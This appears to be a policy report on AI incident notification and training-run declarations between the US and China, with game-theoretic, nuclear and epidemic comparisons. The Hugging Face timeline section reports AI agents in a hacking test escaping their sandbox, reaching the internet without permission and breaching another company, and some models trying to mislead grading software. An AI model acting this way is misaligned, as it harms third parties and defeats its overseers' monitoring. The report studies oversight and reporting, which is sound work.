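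8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

He proposes that readers check some of these items against each other. The dates, FLOP, dataset size and expected abilities should be roughly in proportion, and a mismatch should prompt questions.

Belfield wrote this list for the public and for trusted bodies such as a company's home government, so some items need to be removed before one government sends it to a rival. Details of security measures would help a foreign intelligence service break in, and Belfield would withhold them from the public for a similar reason. The table adapts the remaining items and fills them in for the example run.

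| Entry | Example | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Compare the run with earlier ones |
| Dates | Five weeks from 1 March | Judge when a new model could appear |
| Site | A named data centre, or only its region | Compare the declaration with its own observations |
| Purpose | A new general-purpose model | Distinguish a new model from further training of an old one |
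| Safety tests planned | Six weeks of tests for cyber and biological misuse before release | See whether the developer has left time for testing |

The stated purpose is the least informative entry in a declaration. A general-purpose model trained for office work may also be good at finding weaknesses in foreign networks, and the receiving government will plan for that regardless of the declared purpose. The site is more useful and more sensitive, though the largest sites are becoming hard to hide. Belfield argues that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, makes economic sense only for training the most advanced models.

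To be useful, a declaration needs at least a size range, the dates and a reference number that ties later updates to the same run. The receiver needs both the range and the dates to estimate how many chips the developer needs. For the values in the table, the estimate is roughly 83,000 to 250,000 chips of the type described above, and the receiver can then consider whether any site it knows of is large enough.

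The number of declarations would be manageable. In 2024, Belfield expected that regulation could focus on five to ten companies worldwide and that each would be capable of one or two such runs a year. That comes to five to twenty declarations a year.

### How well size tracks capability

Governments would prefer to hear about any model that will be dangerous, whatever the size of its training run. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to base limits on capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, so a compute threshold is the practical substitute.

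The most familiar threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, companies had to notify the US government of ongoing or planned development above that size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model that reached it. The paper recommends a modest role for such thresholds, which is to trigger notification and closer scrutiny. Scher and Thiergart say size is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

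For several years the proxy worked well. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as its much weaker predecessor GPT-2, according to Belfield. By 2025 compute had become a much less reliable way to compare models from different years. Scher and colleagues describe the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the American model gpt-oss-120B as close to the frontier that year. These models took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth and a quarter of GPT-4's total.

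The size of a training run is therefore more useful for comparing models of the same year and type than for comparing models from different years. Developers publish so little that outsiders can confidently estimate this size for only some models. Declarations after each run would help fill this gap, at least for the two governments.

### Hard cases for a threshold

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have caught GPT-4 in 2023 but missed both of the 2025 models. Lowering the threshold over time would account for better algorithms, but the largest runs are also growing. Belfield considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030 and would raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. Scher and colleagues prefer a low threshold as a buffer against better algorithms. In urgent cases, they would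 let the head of the technical body change it immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

Governments could avoid the disagreement by each declaring their ten largest runs of the year, whatever their size. That rule needs no revision as runs grow, but officials can't be certain which runs qualify until the year ends. They would still need a FLOP threshold, reviewed annually, for advance declarations.

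A developer can also split a run to stay below the threshold. For example, it could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save it, and later resume with another 9 × 10²⁵ under a new project name. Neither part reaches 10²⁶, but the finished model has received 1.8 × 10²⁶. The remedy is to count all the training a model has had, including that of any earlier model it was built from.

A training run is harder to detect when it is split between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Twenty sites of that size would have the 100,000 chips in the example. The declared total should therefore cover every site used to train the model. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to keep using a few large data centres unless an agreement bans large runs, which would give them a strong reason to hide. A voluntary declaration gives developers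 less reason to split runs than the treaty would, but a government could still split them to conceal its progress.

The compute used in reinforcement learning can be undercounted. In this training, which often follows the main run, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If the trillion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, this takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer then trains on the best tenth, the usual formula gives only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the combined total. The counting rule should include the attempts, and the hardware figure is the better guide here because generating them uses the chips too.

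Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training. They also limit further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Many of the older models are already freely available, so a government cannot stop people from using them, but it may be able to stop large modifications.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, remains a problem even with better counting. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of such outputs would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The computation that produced the stronger model would be counted only in the total of the developer that trained it, possibly in the other country.

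The Center for American Progress reports that after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If the officials are right, China could accurately declare the size of a training run and the figure would still understate the model's strength. A declaration could include an entry for any outside model that supplied much of the training data, but a company that used those outputs without permission would be unlikely to fill it in.

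A training threshold does not cover the computation used to run a model after training, however large. A developer can often get better answers from an existing model by letting it work longer on each question or by running many copies together. If the trillion-parameter model generates 100,000 tokens on one hard problem, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, far too little to declare. Working on 600 million such problems would take as much computation as the whole training run, without any new training run taking place. Scher and colleagues also note that a new way of prompting an old model (wording the instructions it receives) could make it perform much better on critical tests.

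The two governments would need other information to follow this kind of progress. The advance notices of major deployments and annual hardware reports that Scher and colleagues suggest for the voluntary stage would be a start, because they show how much computing power a country has to run its models as well as to train them.

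## How a government learns what its own developers have done

Private companies usually see an AI incident or plan a training run before any official hears of it. For Washington to send Beijing an accurate incident notice, an engineer has to notice that something is wrong and recognise what it is. Someone then has to tell the company's managers, the company has to tell the government, and officials have to agree to tell a rival. The news can stop at any of these points, and it stopped at several in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

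### The Hugging Face timeline

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff had let the test continue. About a month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after another problem on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs that it believed had fixed the fault, then resumed training.

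Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, a new alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting down the test, still without connecting it to Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence.

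The last column of the table shows the most that the US government could have told another government on each date.

| Date (2026) | Event | What Washington could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff examine an alert and let the test continue | Nothing |
| 4–6 July | OpenAI investigates a second problem and makes repairs | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
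| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An AI agent of unknown origin attacked a company |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | No change |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | The probable source, if OpenAI passes it on |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | The source, which everyone now knows |

Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company noticed only after the FBI had heard of the breach. Both accounts can be true because OpenAI's alert of 19 July came three days after Hugging Face said it had gone to law enforcement.

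It is less clear when OpenAI told the government. In remarks reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities but gave no date. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had notified the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies.

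### Detection, recognition and escalation

Detection depends on what a company monitors. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which examines models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company would then have been warned by about 10 July instead of 19 July. This test favours the system, since OpenAI expanded it after studying the attack. The system also does not yet cover all of the company's work.

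Staff already had an alert on 27 June and misjudged it, so more alerts would not have been enough. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and explains that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An engineer who treats such misbehaviour as a software fault will fix the software and close the case, and OpenAI did much the same in early July.

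OpenAI has since changed its escalation rules. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the default was to let the activity continue. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause a test, isolate systems or notify affected parties. Its published list of such decisions does not include telling a government, so a company could recognise an incident within half an hour and still have nobody assigned to report it.

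### What companies have to report

The main reporting rules cover different events and allow very different amounts of time.

| Measure | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
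| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary access to new models for classified tests | Up to 30 days before release |
| EU AI Act, on incidents | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay |
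| EU AI Act, on large models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after the model reaches that size or the developer knows that it will |
| China's rules on reporting cyber incidents, in force since November 2025 | Larger incidents that affect an operator's networks or data | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators |

Under the executive order, the government learns about models' abilities rather than incidents. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, security agencies will use a secret benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities, and developers are encouraged to submit those models before release. Asia Society describes federal powers to monitor frontier models or control their release as practically non-existent. The order would probably not have revealed the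 July attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release date from which to count the 30 days.

China's deadlines are the shortest in the table, but they apply to the organisation whose network suffers the incident. A Chinese hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack within hours, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything, since its own network would still be working normally. China's National Emergency Response Plan covers AI security incidents, but it mainly sets out how authorities should respond once they know of an emergency. Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI, so officials who receive a report might struggle to tell whether a model caused the damage.

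Only the EU has a general requirement that developers declare large models. SB 53 covers developers based on the size of their training runs but does not require them to report those runs. The earlier federal reporting requirement ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. An American company that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to report it to the EU but not to the US government. If the United States now agreed to declare large training runs to China, it would have to rely on companies to volunteer the figures.

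### Why California's law did not cover the attack

SB 53 comes closest to a duty on American developers to report incidents like the one in July. Its text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage;
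3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July attack injured nobody and caused no damage on that scale, so the first three definitions do not apply. An earlier draft of the law might have covered it. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law's stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the new maximum is 0.2% of that.

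The fourth definition is less clear-cut. KQED reported that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running, but the text excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI later found that some models had tried to mislead their grading software, although there was little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. A lawyer could argue that this met the definition, or that it did not raise catastrophic risk enough to count. Politico concluded that the attack fell outside the rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

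In August, OpenAI itself called for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The July attack closely fits that description. Mandatory monitoring would also improve detection, which a reporting deadline cannot do.

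### What the timeline means for deadlines

A deadline that runs from discovery needs a clear starting date, and the July attack has more than one possible date. If OpenAI discovered the problem with the alert of 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. If it discovered the problem on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. A company that may wait until it is certain can delay its report by investigating slowly, so the deadline should run from when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect its own system. OpenAI had such grounds by 20 July at the latest, and its first report could have described the link to Hugging Face as probable.

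Delays at each stage also add up. Suppose that SB 53 had covered the attack, and that the United States had promised to notify China within 24 hours of learning about an incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find the link. It could then have taken 15 days to inform California. If the state had alerted Washington at once and Washington had used its full 24 hours, Beijing would have received the notice on 5 August:

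9 + 15 + 1 = 25 days after the attack began.

Nobody would have missed a deadline, but the real delay could have been longer because California is allowed, but not required, to pass incident reports to the federal government. Before doing so, state officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A promise of notice within 24 hours would mean little unless each government also set a short deadline for its own companies and required state or provincial offices to forward reports immediately.

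Slow discovery can make an honest answer look like a lie. Suppose the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, and the Chinese government had asked on 17 July whether an American developer was responsible. The US government could have truthfully replied that it knew of no such developer. Three days later, Chinese officials would have had reason to think it had lied. A safer reply would have been that no developer had reported such an incident and that the government was asking developers to check.

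Such a question could also speed up discovery. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July without suspecting its own agents. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, they found that Hugging Face had uncovered the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The channel should therefore let a government that has been attacked send technical traces to the other side and request that it ask its developers about them, even before either side knows who is responsible.

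### Incidents that the rules miss

The July attack most clearly exposed the gap in reporting on models used only inside a company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency agency, Cal OES, describes a portal that receives the summaries confidentially. But these summaries cover potential risks and may not mention a recent incident. The EU AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so regulators probably would not have learned of the prototype through it either.

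A government doesn't need a company's report to learn of an incident in its own military or intelligence projects, but secrecy rules may prevent those who know from telling the officials who run a civilian channel. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act solves this, because SB 53 leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk and the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Secrecy can also cover work on commercial models. According to Asia Society, US nuclear security officials have tested Anthropic's models for proliferation risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. If a test revealed a dangerous fault, officials would probably have to declassify the finding before they could warn anyone abroad.

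When a company operates abroad, it may be unclear which government should send the notice. Suppose a Chinese developer tests an agent in a rented data centre in Malaysia, and the agent breaks into an American bank. Malaysian officials may learn of it before Chinese ones, and China's rules apply to networks inside China. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian authorities about the Medicare portal. That helped Australia but would not have ensured that Washington knew. The United States and China could settle this by agreeing that the developer's home government sends the notice, wherever the computers are. Each government would then have to require its companies to report incidents at their foreign sites.

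Incidents involving openly released models are the hardest for a government to learn about. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the developer of an open model may never discover it. Reports will have to come from victims and other outsiders, and California accepts them from the public. This gap affects Beijing more than Washington, because Chinese companies release many of their strongest models openly. If criminals used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might know less about the incident than the hospital did. Both governments should treat the origin of such a model as a technical detail, not as evidence of who was responsible.

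### Whether to wait for better reporting

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The order matters because, without required reporting, a government may stay silent about an incident simply because it does not know about it. A rival that takes this silence as reassurance will be misled even though no one has lied. Asia Society adds that a leaders' agreement without capable agencies behind it tends to produce "a channel rather than a process", and notes that the AI dialogue the two governments began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

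Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that this could cause confusion. They would still start negotiating a channel now, because negotiation takes time, the risks are growing quickly, and a voluntary arrangement has little downside. They want the two governments to improve domestic reporting at the same time.

The July attack supports starting the exchange now. No AI law required a report, yet by 16 July the victim had gone to law enforcement with a fact worth sharing, and five days later OpenAI named itself. Governments could have shared both pieces of news through a channel. Better laws will take time to write and test, and if governments wait for a finished system before they start sharing, they might miss several years of incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, treats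 SB 53 as a first step and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

In the meantime, the two governments could tell each other what their domestic rules cover and where the gaps are, so that each is less likely to mistake a lack of reports for a lack of incidents. American officials could explain, for example, that they have no general right to be told about incidents that occur during a company's internal tests. Each notice could also state whether the information came from the developer, the victim or the government's own investigation.

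Training-run declarations are less urgent than incident notices, since a late incident notice can leave a hospital exposed. Before a government starts declaring runs to its rival, it should require its own companies to report large ones. If it declares only the runs they choose to mention, the rival will get an incomplete list.

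## Why a government would report its own accidents

A government that learns of an AI incident at one of its companies has to decide whether to tell a rival. The rival may blame it, punish it or learn something useful from the report, whereas the incident may never come out if the government stays silent. Governments have faced much the same decision after nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

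### The incentive as an inequality

Four quantities describe the decision:

- h is the benefit of reporting, such as help from the other side or a misreading avoided;
- q is the chance that the other side finds out anyway;
- L is the loss to the government if the other side discovers that it concealed the incident;
- r is the cost of reporting, including blame, sanctions and lost secrets.

A government that reports gains h and pays r. One that conceals expects to lose qL on average. Reporting is the better choice when h − r is greater than −qL, which is the same as

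h + qL > r.

Suppose, for illustration, that h = 1, L = 10 and r = 5. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for AI. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.2, then h + qL is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, which is less than r, and the government conceals the incident. If q is 0.5, h + qL is 6 and the government reports it. The government switches from concealing to reporting at q = (r − h) / L, which is 0.4 here.

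In practice, officials have to guess q, and they may care more about their own careers than about the country's losses. The inequality also applies only to incidents the government knows about.

### What a rival can believe

Even if a government reports an accident, its rival has to judge whether the report is true. Economists have studied this problem under different assumptions about whether the receiver can check a message.

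Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. The receiver cannot check the message, and the sender faces no penalty for lying. They found that when the two want different outcomes, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth.

For example, suppose incidents have a severity between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The receiving government wants its response to match the severity, but the sender always prefers a response one point milder. The receiver cannot trust an exact figure, because a sender with an incident of 6 would report 5. The sender can still be believed if it uses only two broad labels, "minor" for incidents up to 7 and "serious" for those above 7. The receiver responds at the middle of the range each label covers, which is 3.5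 for "minor" and 8.5 for "serious". A sender with an incident of exactly 7 wants a response of 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5, so no sender gains by choosing the wrong label. If the sender wants a response at least 2.5 points milder, the boundary moves up to 10, every incident becomes "minor" and the label carries no information.

Parties with identical interests can share everything they know, while talk between parties with exactly opposed interests is worthless, according to lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. The United States and China fall somewhere between these extremes. Both lose if one mistakes a malfunction for an attack, so a notice about an escaped AI agent can be informative. Their interests are further apart on the size of a training run.

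Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied claims that the sender can prove. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* summarises their assumption that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a government's worst incident of the month rates 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, with 4 the most severe. If the government says nothing, its rival expects the average, 2.5. A government with a 1 or a 2 would rather prove it than let the rival assume something worse. The rival then expects silent governments to average 3.5, so a government with a 3 also reports its incident. Only a government with a 4 stays silent, and the rival can infer the rating from its silence.

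This result holds only if the sender can prove what it reports without much harm to itself and the receiver is certain that the sender has the information. Neither condition currently holds for AI incidents, because proof may expose secrets and a government that reports nothing may have heard nothing from its companies.

Competitors have a particular reason to mislead each other. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, proved that firms able to send misleading information will always do so. *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* explains that his model has two firms with linear demand and private production costs. Each firm wants its rival to believe its costs are low, because the rival then expects strong competition and produces less.

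A government declaring its training runs may be tempted to misreport them, much as a firm may be tempted to lie to a rival about its costs. Suppose the market price is 100 minus total output, and one firm has a unit cost of 40 and its rival a unit cost of 10. If the first firm is honest, it earns 100. If it claims a cost of 10 and the rival believes it, the rival cuts its output from 40 to 30 and the first firm earns 225. A rival that understands this will ignore the claim. It is less clear which way a government would misreport. It might exaggerate its training runs to discourage its rival, or understate them to avoid provoking a race.

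Ziv's remedy is to attach a cost to the message that only an honest sender would accept. He found that the benefits of sharing exceed this cost in some cases but not in others.

### What repeated dealing changes

These results describe a single encounter. Governments that expect to keep exchanging notices can punish a lie later by withholding their own notices or ignoring the liar's, which makes L larger.

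Suppose that a government loses 1 immediately if its concealment is discovered, that each future exchange is worth 1 to it, and that after every exchange there is a 90% chance of another. The future exchanges are then worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on, or 9 in total. Adding the immediate loss gives the L of 10 in the first example. If the chance of another exchange falls to 50%, the future exchanges are worth only 1 and L drops to 2. Even when the chance of discovery is 0.5, h + qL is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is below the r of 5, so the government conceals. Officials who doubt that the AI channel will outlast the trade truce in January 2027 therefore have less reason to be honest over it in November 2026.

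A government that retaliates by withholding a warning about a criminal method leaves hospitals in the other country exposed, and the criminals may next use the same method in its own country. It may also be punishing an honest government whose companies were slow to discover an incident, so it should ask for an explanation before it retaliates.

Letting the receiver of a notice reply with questions can also make the exchange more informative. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has private information.

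Training-run declarations depend even more on reciprocity than incident notices do. A normal run puts nobody in immediate danger, so the other government has little help to offer. A government that declares its runs benefits mainly from receiving the other side's declarations, so if one side stops, the other has little reason to continue.

### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The plant's managers at first told their superiors that the reactor was intact. By the next afternoon the authorities knew enough to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat but did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactivity that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish diplomats began asking questions in Moscow, and that evening the Soviet government published a few sentences about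 the accident.

The delay left other countries less time to protect people. Poland did not start giving children iodine until 29 April, and iodine works best when taken before or soon after exposure.

On the illustrative numbers, the Soviet government should have reported at once. The wind was carrying the evidence abroad, so q was close to 1 and the left side of the inequality was close to 11. The government did not report early, despite the high chance of discovery. Soviet leaders may have misjudged that chance, or the size of the accident during the first day. They may also have thought that the harm from admitting a disaster would be far greater than 5.

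States adopted a treaty on nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The treaty obliges a state to notify the IAEA and any countries that the accident may affect "forthwith". The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the amount of radioactive material released and its likely spread, with updates as the emergency develops (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

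The convention leaves governments several ways to stay silent or limit their exposure:

- The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may cross it, in a way that could matter for another country's safety. Below that threshold, notification is voluntary.
- "Forthwith" has no definition in hours, and the text sets no penalty for a late report.
- A state can supply details in confidence, which restricts how the receivers may use them.
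- On joining, a state can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice.
- Any member can leave with a year's notice.

In the inequality, the convention raised L a little, because a government that hides a serious accident now also breaks a treaty. A companion convention on emergency assistance, adopted the same day, raised h. European countries separately raised q by strengthening their networks of radiation monitors after Chernobyl. None of these steps much reduced the harm a government suffers from admitting an accident.

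In autumn 2017, the monitors detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, over much of Europe. The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region about it, and none reported an event that could explain the cloud, according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes the release as probably the largest single accidental one from civilian nuclear reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel.

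Other countries narrowed down the source without an admission. European regulators concluded that the release most plausibly came from the area between the Volga and the Urals, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* describes an analysis of more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, which identified Russia's Mayak reprocessing complex as a likely source. Hopp and colleagues then examined an air filter from Vienna. Its mix of ruthenium isotopes matched the used fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses from one type of Russian civilian power reactor, and did not fit making plutonium for weapons.

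Russia has consistently denied that Mayak was responsible. Its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, argued that a release that large would have set off alarms and contaminated staff, and said an independent laboratory had found no excess exposure in 250 employees. A commission set up by a Russian research institute did not reach a joint conclusion on the source. ENSREG, the group of European regulators, asked Russia about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer.

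If the release did come from Mayak, Russia faced very little penalty for concealing it. With h = 1, r = 5 and L = 1, a government conceals an accident even if discovery is certain, because h + L is 2, which is less than r. L is also lower when another country can persuasively dispute the evidence, because other governments are then less willing to impose a penalty.

The convention might not have required a report in any case. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA said the measured concentrations were far below levels that call for protecting the public. A high threshold for AI notices would likewise exempt some incidents from reporting, as the Medicare breach shows.

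### Disease outbreaks

Governments have a much longer record of reporting disease. A country announces outbreaks early, and in return other countries limit the measures that damage its trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to an international conference on cholera in 1851. Under international rules of 1951, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had 24 hours to report cholera, yellow fever or plague. Many did not, often because they feared for their trade and tourism.

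SARS, a severe respiratory disease, showed how much harm a delay in reporting can do. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) reports that WHO received an early alert from automated monitoring of online media on 27 November 2002, but China dismissed its request for information. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* recounts that China reported 300 cases and five deaths the next day, and later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November. China's report came 87 days after that date. The disease spread to 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion.

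In April 2003 China's leaders dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Individual officials therefore bore part of the loss from discovery, but only months after the decisions that mattered.

The revised International Health Regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2005, give a government 24 hours to notify WHO once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency, whatever the disease. Before the reform, WHO could not warn its members about an outbreak without the affected country's consent. Now it can share information from other sources if that country does not cooperate and the risk is large enough, a change Ge considers more important than the deadline. A government that stays silent can therefore expect others to hear of the outbreak anyway, which raises q.

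The new rules had mixed results at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China picked up a public statement from Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO requested details on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, although the regulations require a first answer within 24 hours. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

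The world heard of COVID-19 much sooner than it had heard of SARS, but WHO learned of it from a public statement, not a formal notice. The rule that governments must notify WHO within 24 hours did not ensure a full account, and the 24 hours start only after a government has made its own assessment, which leaves room for delay.

Reporting promptly can hurt the country that does it, as South Africa found in 2021. Its scientists identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the government informed WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its ability to detect new variants. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November,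 so it had reached Europe before South Africa's report.

South Africa probably could not have kept the variant secret for long, and its early report gave vaccine makers and hospitals more time. But any government that saw the bans could expect a higher r the next time.

Such bans are common even when health officials advise against them. WHO recommended no trade or travel restrictions during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but 47 countries imposed them anyway. *Domestic Politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) argues that governments use barriers as political cover at home. A president who closes a border looks active, whether or not the closure slows the disease. This makes promises of restraint hard to believe. According to *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017), the central difficulty is that states cannot credibly commit to avoiding excessive measures once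 a country has announced an outbreak.

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. The amendments, in force since September 2025, created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", promised better access to medical products and set up a mechanism to help countries find funding. They also established a committee that supports compliance but has no power to punish. These changes mainly increase h. They do not prevent another round of bans like those after Omicron, and the United States rejected them in July 2025.

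### How strongly incentives affect reporting

The clearest statistical evidence comes from meningitis reporting in Africa, where the risks and rewards both changed within a decade. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported cases risked extra scrutiny of their citizens at the border. From 1996, an international group coordinated by WHO supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

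*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compares how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis in each period. After the Hajj rule, about 5% of countries a year stopped reporting cases, compared with the trend before 1988. Once vaccine was available in return for reporting, about 6% more countries reported each year. Measles reporting did not change in the same way, so a general change in the quality of health statistics is an unlikely explanation.

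The chance of discovery mattered too. Reporting fell much more outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of outbreaks. A sudden report of no cases from a country in the belt would not have been believable, while a country outside it could deny an outbreak more easily.

Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that their design cannot prove causation. WHO also introduced a standard method of counting cases in 1996. That change should have had its greatest effect inside the belt, but the larger increase came outside it.

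Ge used WHO's public outbreak reports on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 to test the effect of a higher chance of discovery. In Ge's model, powerful countries respond to an outbreak with a mixture of aid and travel bans. Countries close to them get more aid and fewer bans, so they report willingly. Isolated countries expect the opposite and conceal outbreaks unless WHO is likely to expose them. The 2005 reform should therefore have affected isolated countries most.

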